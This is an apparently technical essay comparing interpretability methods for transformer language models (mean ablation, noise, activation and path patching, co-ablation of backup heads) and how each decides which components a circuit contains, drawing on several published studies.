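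Path patching is one way to measure how much of a score comes from this spread, because it can block any influence that passes through other heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses it to separate a head's direct effect from its effects on later components. A researcher could run path patching with average activations as the replacement and compare the result with ordinary mean ablation. But blocking influence through other heads also removes legitimate effects. The duplicate token heads influence the answer through other heads, so their direct effect on the logits would be a poor measure of their importance to IOI.

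### Metrics that count any damage

Whether general damage raises a score depends partly on the metric. On the earlier IOI prompt, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, with the remaining 49.6% spread over other words. The next two examples apply different kinds of damage to this case, and their consequences are again invented.

In the first case, the network partly loses the information that a name should come next. The probabilities of both names halve, and those of the other words rise in proportion. The odds of "Mary" over "John" are still 35 to 1, so the logit difference doesn't change. The KL divergence from the clean output is 0.146.

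In the second case, the network gives the two names the same total probability as before but splits it evenly, with 25.2% for each. The logit difference falls from 3.56 to 0, and the KL divergence is 0.285.

Damage that doesn't affect the choice between the names scores half as high on KL divergence as damage that abolishes the choice. The probability of "Mary" distinguishes the two even less, because it falls to about 25% in both cases. Mean ablation over general text often causes the first kind of damage, so combining it with a metric that measures the whole output gives low-level components two ways to score high.

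KL divergence is still useful. Some heads lower the model's score for the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can seem to perform as well as the full model or better. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that KL divergence penalises such a circuit because it counts deviations in either direction, but that it also tracks variation the researcher may not care about. It is suited to testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's output, which is a different question from what determines the choice between two names.

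For small Gaussian noise, a KL divergence score measures only the output's sensitivity to the component. This is because the divergence has zero gradient on the clean run, and its second derivatives there depend only on the output probabilities and on how steeply the logits respond to the component.

### When the explanation fails

In the invented example, mean-ablating *g* gives a score of 4 × (1 − the average of *g*). The score is 3.2 when the average is 0.2, 0.4 when it is 0.9, and zero when it is 1. If every prompt in the reference distribution needs the same general processing as the test prompt, the average already contains that processing and the background part of the score disappears.

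Wang and colleagues aimed for this when they averaged within sentence templates. The argument therefore applies fully to averages over general text, but much less to averages over prompts closely similar to the test prompt. This may partly explain why mean ablation agreed with matched-prompt patching far better than zero ablation did in Li and Janson's comparison on IOI, although zero ablation also does more damage through spoofing.

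A low-level component that reads the swapped word still gets a nonzero patching score. If *g* falls from 1 to 0.7 on the corrupted prompt because the new name is less familiar, the corrupted logit difference becomes −2.8 and the gap between the prompts becomes 6.8. Patching the corrupted value of *g* into the clean run now lowers *D* from 4 to 2.8, a drop of 18% of the gap.

The typos studied by Labiosa and colleagues are an extreme case, because the two inputs differ in spelling and patching should therefore find the components that process it. Restoring clean activations helped most in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B, where one would expect a model to repair spelling. The typos disturbed other layers more. Across layers, disturbance and recovery had a correlation between −0.72 and −0.88 in the two models. Because neighbouring layers are similar, each correlation rests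 on the equivalent of only three to five independent data points, but the results do not support the idea that the most disturbed layers matter most for the answer.

Patching can also cause damage of its own. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches to French when a trigger phrase appears. Patching clean MLP outputs into a run with a scrambled trigger gave scores of −5% to −20% throughout layers 5 to 30. The paper attributes these negative scores to a mismatch between the patched output and the corrupted activations around it, and doesn't conclude that all these blocks suppress French. If a component's output differs between the two runs, patching it can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the chosen difference between the inputs.

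### Necessary components and specific components

In the invented example, the low-level component that ablation finds is relevant to the behaviour. With *g* = 0, the logit difference is zero however strong the task signal is, so the behaviour can't occur without *g*. The high ablation score is correct as a measure of whether the model needs this component here.

What *g* lacks is specificity. Suppose the network has a second behaviour, such as matching a verb to its subject, with a logit difference of *E = 4 · g · u*, where *u* = 1 is the signal for the right verb form and averages 0. Mean ablation then gives:

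| Component | Cost to *D* (choosing the name) | Cost to *E* (choosing the verb form) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| *t* | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the first column, *g* looks almost as important to the choice of name as *t*, and the second column shows that *g* is just as important to the verb. Mean ablation can therefore help to identify components specific to one behaviour if the researcher repeats it on unrelated behaviours. The effects of ablation must be on comparable scales, for example as shares of each behaviour's clean logit difference, and the answer depends on which other behaviours the researcher picks. Specificity is also a matter of degree, since a component may serve two tasks out of a hundred.

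One can object that shared components belong in any explanation of a behaviour. A model must recognise "Mary" and "John" as names before it can choose between them, so an account that starts after that step leaves out part of how the model gets from text to answer. If the model fails on misspelt names, the cause may lie in the omitted components. A circuit that is supposed to work alone also needs them, as Hanna and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement.

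Most circuit studies investigate a contrast, such as why the model said "Mary" rather than "John". The general processing was in place for both answers, so it can't explain the choice. Similarly, someone explaining why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't would name the faulty wiring and not the oxygen, which was present in both. If the same early blocks appeared in the explanation of every behaviour, a researcher couldn't use them to explain how one behaviour differs from another.

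The reply is convincing for that question, but the shared components are still needed to run a behaviour on part of the network. They can be held fixed when the aim is to find where in the model the name is selected.

A patching score of zero also doesn't prove that a component is shared. For example, a head could detect sentences of the IOI type and switch on the rest of the circuit. Its output would be the same for two prompts that differ only in which name repeats, so patching would give it a score of zero, as it does for *g*. But ablating that head would leave the model's other behaviours intact.

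## Which components the methods pick out in experiments

To test directly whether ablation and noise favour low-level components, a researcher would run mean ablation, Gaussian noising and activation patching on the same components and prompts, list the top scorers under each, and check what those components do in other tasks. None of the studies discussed so far does all of this, so the evidence has to come from partial comparisons. Li and Janson ran mean ablation and matched-prompt patching on the same 156 components, but the rank correlation between the two methods doesn't show which components scored highest. Zhang and Nanda name the heads they found with noise and with token replacement, but didn't try mean ablation. Li and Subramani tested whether components are specific to a task, but chose the components with approximations of patching and used ablation only to test them.

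### Heads found with noise and with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda searched the same 144 heads of GPT-2 small on two unrelated tasks, IOI and completing a range of years. Comparing the two lists gives a rough check on noise. A head that is useful across tasks should appear on both lists, and the table shows the heads that do.

| Metric | On both lists with token replacement | On both lists with noise |
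|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | none | 8.6, 8.10 |
| Probability | none | 5.5 |
| KL divergence | 10.7 | 5.5 |

Noise produced slightly more overlap, which is expected if it favours general components, but the difference is tiny. When logit difference is the metric, each noise list has eight heads, and two random lists of eight out of 144 would share 0.4 heads on average. The shared heads also aren't obviously low-level. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 are S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, and restoring 8.6 helped on IOI but hurt on the years task.

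On IOI, every head that either corruption detected belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues had already found. This includes heads 3.0 and 0.10, which only noise detected. Both are early duplicate token heads, which identify repeated tokens, a fairly basic task that IOI depends on.

Token replacement can pick out early heads too. With logit difference as the metric, it detected three first-layer heads in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, all at the position of the argument name the model has to repeat. Gaussian noising detected one of these three, along with two early heads at other positions.

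These results give little support to the idea that Gaussian noising picks out many low-level heads. But all of these searches covered only attention heads, and the components most likely to do low-level processing are MLP blocks, which the documentation model lacks.

### The first MLP block in GPT-2

GPT-2's first MLP block is the best-known component of this kind. In a footnote, Zhang and Nanda attribute the large effects at GPT-2 XL's first three layers to this block, which they say influences the output "regardless of the task".

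They restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers. The windows centred on layers 0, 1 and 2 include layer 0, but the window centred on layer 3 covers layers 1 to 5. A single influential MLP block at layer 0 would therefore raise only the first three scores.

The footnote cites Wang and colleagues on IOI and Hase and colleagues on factual recall, and those two studies can't support a claim as broad as "regardless of the task". The footnote accompanies a figure with results for both noise and token replacement and doesn't distinguish between them, which suggests but doesn't establish that the block also stands out under token replacement. We should expect it to, because the first MLP block works on the landmark's name almost directly. Its output will change when the name does, so matched prompts don't filter it out.

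Gould and colleagues give a clearer idea of what such a block contributes in their account of successor heads, which starts with the first MLP block. They passed the embedding of "Monday" through that block and then through a single attention head, and converted the result directly into logits. "Tuesday" had a higher logit than the other days.

They then examined the block's output in Pythia-1.4B. A linear map trained to recover the original token from it was right for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens it hadn't seen. The output also contains information about order, since a classifier trained to read the last digit of ordinary numbers correctly placed 94 of 102 other items, such as months, number words and Roman numerals. But a decoder that estimates what the model would predict from this stage found the successor less than 1% of the time. It mostly found common continuations, such as "time" after "first".

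The block therefore turns tokens into representations that the successor head can use, which is low-level processing in the sense used here. Ablating it would correctly show that succession depends on it, but it would show the same for any other task that depends on which word is present. The whole block's score also combines this general processing with much narrower functions. Gould and colleagues ablated the block's neurons one at a time, and among the 16 that mattered most for counting up, the most common pattern was firing at every tenth number.

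### Testing circuits on other tasks

Li and Subramani ran the most thorough test of specificity. They used two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components (attention heads and MLP blocks). The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, answering a question about an object's colour from a passage, and easy and hard sets of multiple-choice science questions.

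For each model and task, they did the following:

1. Score every component on 1,000 prompts and select the top 10% for each prompt.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of the prompts.
3. Ablate the whole circuit on 200 new prompts and measure the loss of accuracy.
4. Compare this with the loss from ablating a random set of the same size, and with the loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

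They scored components with two approximations of activation patching, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both multiply the difference between clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, but RelP modifies the gradient, for example by treating attention weights as constants. They repeated the whole procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

Two numbers summarise the results:

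- necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy
- specificity gap = loss from ablating the task's own circuit − average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The specificity gap is in percentage points of accuracy. A gap of zero means a task's accuracy falls as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
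|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Removing EAP-IG's component circuits did far more damage than removing a random set, so they look important by the usual test. But they were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing the addition circuit, for example, would typically hurt science questions about as much as removing the science circuit. RelP did a little better on average, but only because of the two Gemma models, where its specificity gap was about 13 points under zero ablation. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

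Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 89% of the components selected for a prompt, but only 4% of the neurons.

Two circuits could share a general core and still each have a task-specific part. Li and Subramani tested this by splitting pairs of component circuits into the part they share and the parts unique to each. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the part unique to a task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as its own. For addition, however, removing the unique components cut its own accuracy by 95% and accuracy on other tasks by 25%.

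When only the top 1% of components were selected for each prompt, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models. Specificity was rare when 5% or more were selected.

The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit. This similarity is surprising because mean ablation should have been less disruptive than zero ablation to low-level components. The averages came from the corrupted prompts of the task under test, so they should have preserved much of the general processing that those prompts share.

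One likely reason is that science questions differ in wording and length. The average activation at the fortieth token, for example, mixes unrelated words in unrelated roles and also loses much of the general processing. Ablating dozens of components at once may also disrupt later layers, regardless of which constants replace them.

### Random sets of the same size

The comparison with random sets matters because removing any tenth of a network is likely to do some damage. Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. Near the end, removing the colour task's circuit, built from the top 30% of components, cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing random sets of the same size cut it to 38–63%. With circuits built from the top 10%, removing random sets did as much damage as removing the circuits.

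In the main experiment, Li and Subramani draw each random control set from outside the circuit and aim to match the circuit's numbers of heads and MLP blocks. But their counts imply that every EAP-IG component circuit in the table contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, which leaves too few for the control. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, so its control can't contain any. If heads replaced the missing blocks, the control would probably do less damage, and the circuit would look more necessary than it is.

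The bias could also go the other way for RelP, whose circuits lie later in the network. Random sets drawn from the rest of the network may include the earliest MLP blocks, and losing those could ruin performance on any task. This might explain part of RelP's low necessity score, although nobody has tested it. The specificity gap avoids both problems because it compares circuits with each other and doesn't use the random sets.

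### What the shared components do

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only 4% of the model's components.

Circuits this large would share some blocks by chance. By Li and Subramani's counts, the six circuits contain about 28, 16, 19, 16, 21 and 20 of the 28 blocks. If each task had chosen that many at random, the expected number common to all six would be

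28 × (28/28) × (16/28) × (19/28) × (16/28) × (21/28) × (20/28) ≈ 3.3

The actual number was 14, and it couldn't have exceeded 16, the size of the smallest set. The tasks evidently favour the same blocks.

The overlap in Gemma 2 2B is less informative, because any two circuits had to share most of their components. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, and each prompt's selection has room for 24 components. MLP blocks filled more than 80% of those places in every task, and all of them in the addition task.

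The other three shared components in Llama-3.2-3B were attention heads. Li and Subramani measured where each one attends from the end of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task:

- Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text. This makes it an attention sink, a head that places most of its attention on a token with little content.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between that token (42%) and the body of the prompt (39%). In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends unusually strongly to the answer labels.
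- Head 15.18 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, more than 99.9% of the model's heads do. It picks out the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI.

Only the first of these looks like background. Head 15.18 seems to find the important words in any task, so it is general but not low-level. Such a head would rightly pass a patching test, because the information it carries changes when the names or digits change, but it would fail a test of specificity.

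Li and Subramani suggest that the 14 MLP blocks, which they did not analyse, store knowledge, turn tokens into useful representations and adjust information about position. This is plausible, particularly for the early blocks, but their experiment shows only that the blocks matter to all six tasks.

### Why patching-based scores chose shared components

EAP-IG and RelP both start from matched prompts, so matched prompts alone did not ensure that the methods found specific components. This counts against the simple rule that ablation finds general components and patching finds specific ones.

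The approximations may be part of the explanation. The table shows the share of MLP blocks in each Llama-3.2-3B circuit when Li and Subramani selected only the top 1% of components (seven per prompt).

| Task | MLP blocks, EAP-IG | MLP blocks, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 67% | 100% |
| Boolean logic | 100% | 33% |
| IOI | 60% | 0% |
| Object colours | 67% | 17% |
| Science, easy | 100% | 25% |
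| Science, hard | 100% | 25% |

On IOI, a task that researchers have traced to attention heads in GPT-2 small, RelP selected only heads, while EAP-IG selected mostly MLP blocks. Both methods used the same prompts and metric, so the difference must come from how they estimate the effect of a patch.

The choice of approximation affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number found in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. At least one of the methods must therefore rank many components differently from real patching. EAP-IG tracked real patching well in GPT-2 small, but it may not do so in models more than ten times larger. Running real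 patching on the top-ranked blocks would show whether their scores are accurate.

A second possible cause is the metric, the log-probability of the correct answer. Unlike logit difference, it doesn't cancel the effect of a component that raises the logits of all plausible answers equally, such as one that makes the model reply to a science question with one of the letters A to D. But RelP used the same metric and chose far fewer MLP blocks in most tasks, so the metric can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the experiment with logit difference would show how much the metric contributes.

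The choice of prompt pairs could also lead general components to score high. For addition, the corrupted prompt was another problem, such as 25 + 16 in place of 47 + 63, so every component that helps to represent a number could produce a different output. For the multiple-choice tasks, the corrupted prompt had the same answers in a different order, which changes many tokens at once. An early MLP block that turns words into representations will respond to all of these changes.

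The rule for combining results across prompts may also favour general components, because it keeps only those selected on at least half of the prompts. A neuron that responds to the name "Mary" can't be selected often if few prompts contain "Mary". On IOI, for example, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B using features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. Removing the 256 features that recurred most often across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt.

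The best-supported explanation is that whole components are too coarse a unit to separate the tasks. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. If one task depends on a few hundred of them and another on a different few hundred, the block will score high on both tasks even though they share no neurons. Scoring neurons instead of components, with the same prompts, metric and approximation, raised EAP-IG's specificity gap from 0.7 to 29.4 points.

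Some of that increase may come from circuit size. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained fewer than 1% of the model's MLP neurons, while the component circuits contained about a tenth of its components. Ablating a smaller circuit is less likely to damage everything the model does. When Li and Subramani selected the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the gap fell to 18.1 points. This was still far larger than the gap for components, so size is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

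### Components that pass a stricter test

Patching can find heads that are specific to a task, or at least to one step of it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* uses path patching to explain how Gemma 2 9B learns off-by-one addition from examples. The two prompts in each pair contain the same sums, but one has ordinary answers and the other has answers that are one too high. The metric is the logit difference between the ordinary answer and the shifted one. Both the prompts and the metric therefore isolate the extra "+1".

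The search found six heads that attend from the last "=" sign to the answers in earlier examples. Replacing their outputs with those from the ordinary prompt lowered accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0% and restored accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect on accuracy in either task.

Testing ordinary addition is a more demanding control than using only a random set of heads, because ordinary addition requires almost everything that off-by-one addition does. The model still has to read the digits, recognise the pattern of sums and add correctly. If the six heads had done any of that work, removing them should have damaged ordinary addition too.

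The paper also tests the heads by adding their outputs to a prompt that only copies numbers, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and measuring which digits become more likely. One head promoted the next digit up, another suppressed the original digit, and a third promoted all larger digits, so together they added one. Three other heads also contributed meaningfully, although they had scored only 1% to 2% in the search, below the paper's cut-off.

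The six heads aren't specific to addition. Disabling them also hurt performance when the model had to add two instead of one, move a multiple-choice answer along by a letter, shift letters in a cipher, or add in base 8. Without these heads, the model never adjusted the ordinary base-10 sum in 300 base-8 problems, but it kept some ability in the multiple-choice and cipher tasks. The heads seem to apply a shift inferred from examples, whatever the symbols are. Whether they count as specific depends on whether the behaviour under study is off-by-one addition or learning a shift.

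This result is compatible with the one from Li and Subramani. The off-by-one and IOI searches considered only attention heads, so they could not have found an MLP block. Patching studies may produce tidy lists of specialised heads partly because they often leave out the components most likely to do general work.

Two kinds of ablation agree on successor heads, though this is a narrow case. Gould and colleagues measured how much the successor head in Pythia-1.4B helps predict ordinary text, and the table shows the share of that total effect that comes from each type of prompt.

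| Type of prompt | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Next item in a sequence | 27% | 30% |
| Later item in a sequence | 10% | 11% |
| Acronyms | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Copying an earlier word | 8.4% | 6.2% |

The two methods differ by at most 3 percentage points, and both put succession first. As under mean ablation, the choice between direct and indirect effects, as Gould and colleagues define them, mattered far more. Under resampling, succession's share was 33% for direct effects and 5.8% for indirect effects. But these figures describe how one head's contribution is split between types of prompt, so they don't show that the methods would rank hundreds of components alike. The resampled activations also came from random text instead of matched prompts.

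The methods are less likely to agree when the effect is small. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a slight advantage for input-band circuits, but only under resample ablation.

Mean ablation can also rank a specialised head first. Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts from real text that called for the next item in a numbered or lettered list. They mean-ablated each head in turn and measured only its direct effect, so that the change couldn't spread through later layers. On all 64 prompts, the successor head contributed more to the logit of the correct answer than any other head. Measuring only the direct effect removes the main advantage of early components, their many routes to the output. For heads that write to the output themselves, this may move general components down the ranking as much as changing the replacement value would.

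## What patching misses and when ablation is the better tool

Activation patching cancels whatever two matched prompts have in common. A circuit built from patching scores can therefore explain why the model chose one answer over the other, yet fail when a researcher runs it without the rest of the network.

### Circuits that leave out a shared step

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the circuits are small enough to read in full. They tested the models on 20 tasks that each involve choosing between two continuations.

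In one task, a program defines a variable as either a set or a string. When the variable's name appears again, the model has to continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. The two prompts in a pair use the same name and differ only in the definition.

Gao and colleagues worked out a likely mechanism for a version where the variable is always named "current". One attention head copies the name onto the token that shows the variable's type. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type to the end of the prompt.

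Patching between the two prompts changes the type but leaves the name in place, so the components that handle the name score zero, even though the later head needs them to find the right token. Mean ablation over the training text reveals these components because that average doesn't contain the name of any particular variable.

Gao and colleagues conclude that mean ablation gives "much more *complete*" circuits than activation patching. They report that patching made it easier to get good scores in early experiments, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. They give no figures for those experiments, so the example shows how patching can miss a necessary step but not how often it does.

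The advantage comes from the broad reference distribution, because an average over prompts that all used the name "current" would miss the same step. Patching from a prompt that changed both the name and the type would reveal the step, but the scores would mix the effects of the two.

A simpler circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its kind. If the first neuron responds equally to both kinds, patching its activation from a prompt with one kind into a prompt with the other gives it a score of zero, even though the circuit can't work without it.

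Mean ablation over general code would detect that neuron, because most tokens aren't quotation marks. But it would miss the query the head uses to find the mark, which is also part of the circuit. Gao and colleagues found that this query is nearly constant, and that fixing it at one value throughout the training text barely changed the model's loss. Replacing the query with its mean would therefore leave it almost unchanged.

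### How Gao and colleagues checked their circuits

To find each circuit, they trained an on–off switch for every node, meaning a single neuron or channel. A node that is switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training text. They penalised both errors and the number of nodes left on, and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At any loss, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model of similar overall ability.

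They then ran the opposite test, ablating each circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed. Together, the two tests showed that the circuits were enough to do the task when everything else was held at its average, and that the intact model depended on them.

After the search, they rescale and shift the circuit's logits to improve its predictions, which makes the first test easier to pass. They say it is unclear whether this is principled. A circuit that favours the right answer with poorly calibrated confidence could pass because of this adjustment.

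They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. That standard requires that activations an explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable, and that a node it treats as irrelevant be replaceable with any value the node takes on training text. Replacing irrelevant nodes with their averages is a weaker test than the second requirement, which was much harder to satisfy in early results.

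Gao and colleagues argue that the loss of rigour is "not so bad" because unnatural averages should usually hurt a circuit's performance, which makes them more likely to make a good circuit look bad than a bad one look good. Their opposite test also covers Redwood Research's example of a network that switches to module B when module A outputs its average. A search based on mean ablation could wrongly return B alone as the circuit, but ablating B while A still works would leave performance intact and reveal the mistake.

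### Backup heads

GPT-2 small has backups of this kind for the IOI task. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name mover heads, which take over much of the function of the three main name movers when those are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

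Ablation therefore underestimates the importance of both groups. The name movers look nearly dispensable because the backups replace them, and each backup looks unimportant because the name movers are still working. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

Gong and colleagues prove that the usual scores can't always detect a backup. A simplified version of their example has an output of

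*q + (1 − q) · b*

where *q* is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is gone, and *b* is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is gone. With the main component in place, the output is 1 whatever *b* is. Removing the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero, exactly as for an irrelevant component. With the main component gone, the output equals *b*, so the backup determines everything.

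Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed:

growth = size of the head's effect without the name movers − size of its effect with them

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighted by the intact model's output probabilities. This measure doesn't use the correct answer. A head that matters equally with and without the name movers has a growth in effect size of about zero, so the method picks out heads that become important only when the name movers are gone.

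They sorted the other 141 heads by growth and checked where the eight known backups ranked. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ordering would give 0.5 on average.

| Replacement value | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
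| Activation from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random value with the head's usual mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

In the last row, a random value replaces the head's output, whereas Gaussian noising would add the value to it. Mean ablation did best in both columns, but removing the name movers first made more difference than the choice of replacement.

An AUC of 0.941 still leaves false positives. On average, about eight of the 133 other heads rank above a given backup, and only four of the top eight heads were known backups. The known backups are also a favourable target, because Wang and colleagues identified them by removing the name movers and looking for heads whose direct effects changed. A score based on that change reached an AUC of 0.971.

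Two further tests choose heads without using the list of known backups. In the first, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and kept the eight heads with the most growth from compensating by holding them at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random figure varied widely. In the second, they instead removed other sets of three heads that approximately matched the name movers in damage and depth. Growth after these removals ranked the backups no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

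Some of the compensation comes from the normalisation steps between layers, which rescale the remaining signals when a head is ablated. Holding that rescaling fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so the rescaling doesn't explain the result on backups.

Backups also matter for a stricter kind of completeness, introduced by Wang and colleagues. A complete circuit should respond to losing some of its parts in the same way as the full model does. For a circuit *C*, Gong and colleagues measure

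incompleteness = |fall in logit difference in the full model − fall in logit difference in *C*|

when the name movers are removed from each. The circuit without backups scored 0.47. Adding the top eight heads by growth reduced this to 0.24, below the 0.30 of Wang and colleagues' full circuit, while random heads left it at 0.50. Choosing heads simply by the size of their effect after the removal did better still, at 0.18. But ablating those heads disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much, which suggests that they included more general components.

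A researcher has to know the main components before using the method, and the evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Growth was positively correlated with measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests covering four types of mechanism, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12.

As with the OR circuits, patching in one direction misses redundant components. Patching in the other direction finds them but doesn't show whether the model would work without them.

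### Sufficient under patching, unnecessary under ablation

Components can be redundant even if none changes its behaviour to compensate. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this with a two-component case. Suppose their outputs add up to a score, and the model answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

| Intervention | First component | Second component | Score | Answer |
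|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt A | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| None, prompt B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Patch the first component from A into B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Zero the first component on prompt B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Patching either component from prompt A changes the answer on prompt B, so each is sufficient to change it. Zeroing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither is necessary for it. Mean ablation also leaves the answer unchanged. It replaces the component with its average over the two prompts, 0.25, which brings the score on prompt B to −0.25.

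Patching the first component in the other direction, from prompt B into prompt A, still gives a score of 0.5, and the model still answers A. A researcher would think each component decisive after patching only from A into B, but would see a weaker effect after patching only from B into A.

The theorem is about ablations that edit a network's weights, in a simplified model where contributions add up and removing one leaves the others unchanged. The paper also proves that, for a single component, editing its weights has the same effect as editing its output directly, so the example applies to ordinary zero ablation too.

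The assumption that the other contributions stay the same fails in real transformers, because an MLP block's input includes the output of the attention heads in its own layer. The paper tested this on small transformers trained for an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, the simplified model's predictions were less accurate where this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The theorem therefore shows that the two methods can disagree, but not how often they do in language models.

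### Patched activations can be off-distribution too

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching can create a state the network never produces on its own. This can happen even though the inserted activation comes from a real prompt, which is often why researchers prefer patching.

Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching some neurons and not others will eventually produce such points unless every value of one neuron can occur with every value of the others.

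Patching a whole head should also move activations away from their natural distribution, because it combines that head's output on one prompt with the other heads' outputs on another. Grant and colleagues found this shift in three other methods, which add the average difference between two classes, reconstruct activations with a sparse autoencoder, or patch a learned subspace. They didn't measure it for whole heads.

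The unnatural part of an activation can't affect the answer if later layers ignore it, but it becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and add the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B. For one of these inputs, the change activates a unit that is silent on every natural input, and this unit alone switches the answer to A. Real inputs from class A never use that unit, so the experiment doesn't show how the network recognises class A, even though it seems to. In an extended version of the network, the same change gives answer A in one context and a third answer, C, in another where the unaltered network wouldn't give C.

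Grant and colleagues cite a related result by Makelov and colleagues (2023) on subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation, such as its value along one direction. The patch can combine a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant direction, along which the activation's value could affect the answer but never varies between inputs.

Patching part of a head's output can change the answer even when the head doesn't affect the answer on either prompt. Suppose a head outputs (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one. Later layers ignore the first number. A nonzero second number would change the answer, but the head always outputs zero there. During the clean run, a researcher replaces only the sum of the two numbers with its corrupted value, −1, and leaves their difference at its clean value, 1. The patched output is (0, −1), and its nonzero second number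 changes the answer.

Patching the head's whole output would insert (−1, 0) and correctly show no effect. Replacing whole components therefore avoids this particular illusion.

Researchers can reduce the problem when they learn which subspace to patch. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty for patched activations that diverge from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced this divergence without making the patches less accurate. They caution that hidden pathways may still be active even when the divergence is smaller.

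### How the choice of ablation changes the task

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines what these choices do to a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. It finds that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to changes in the ablation method that seem insignificant. It lists six choices:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons
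- whether to replace a part's whole output, one connection or an entire path
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction, destroying the clean signal or restoring it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

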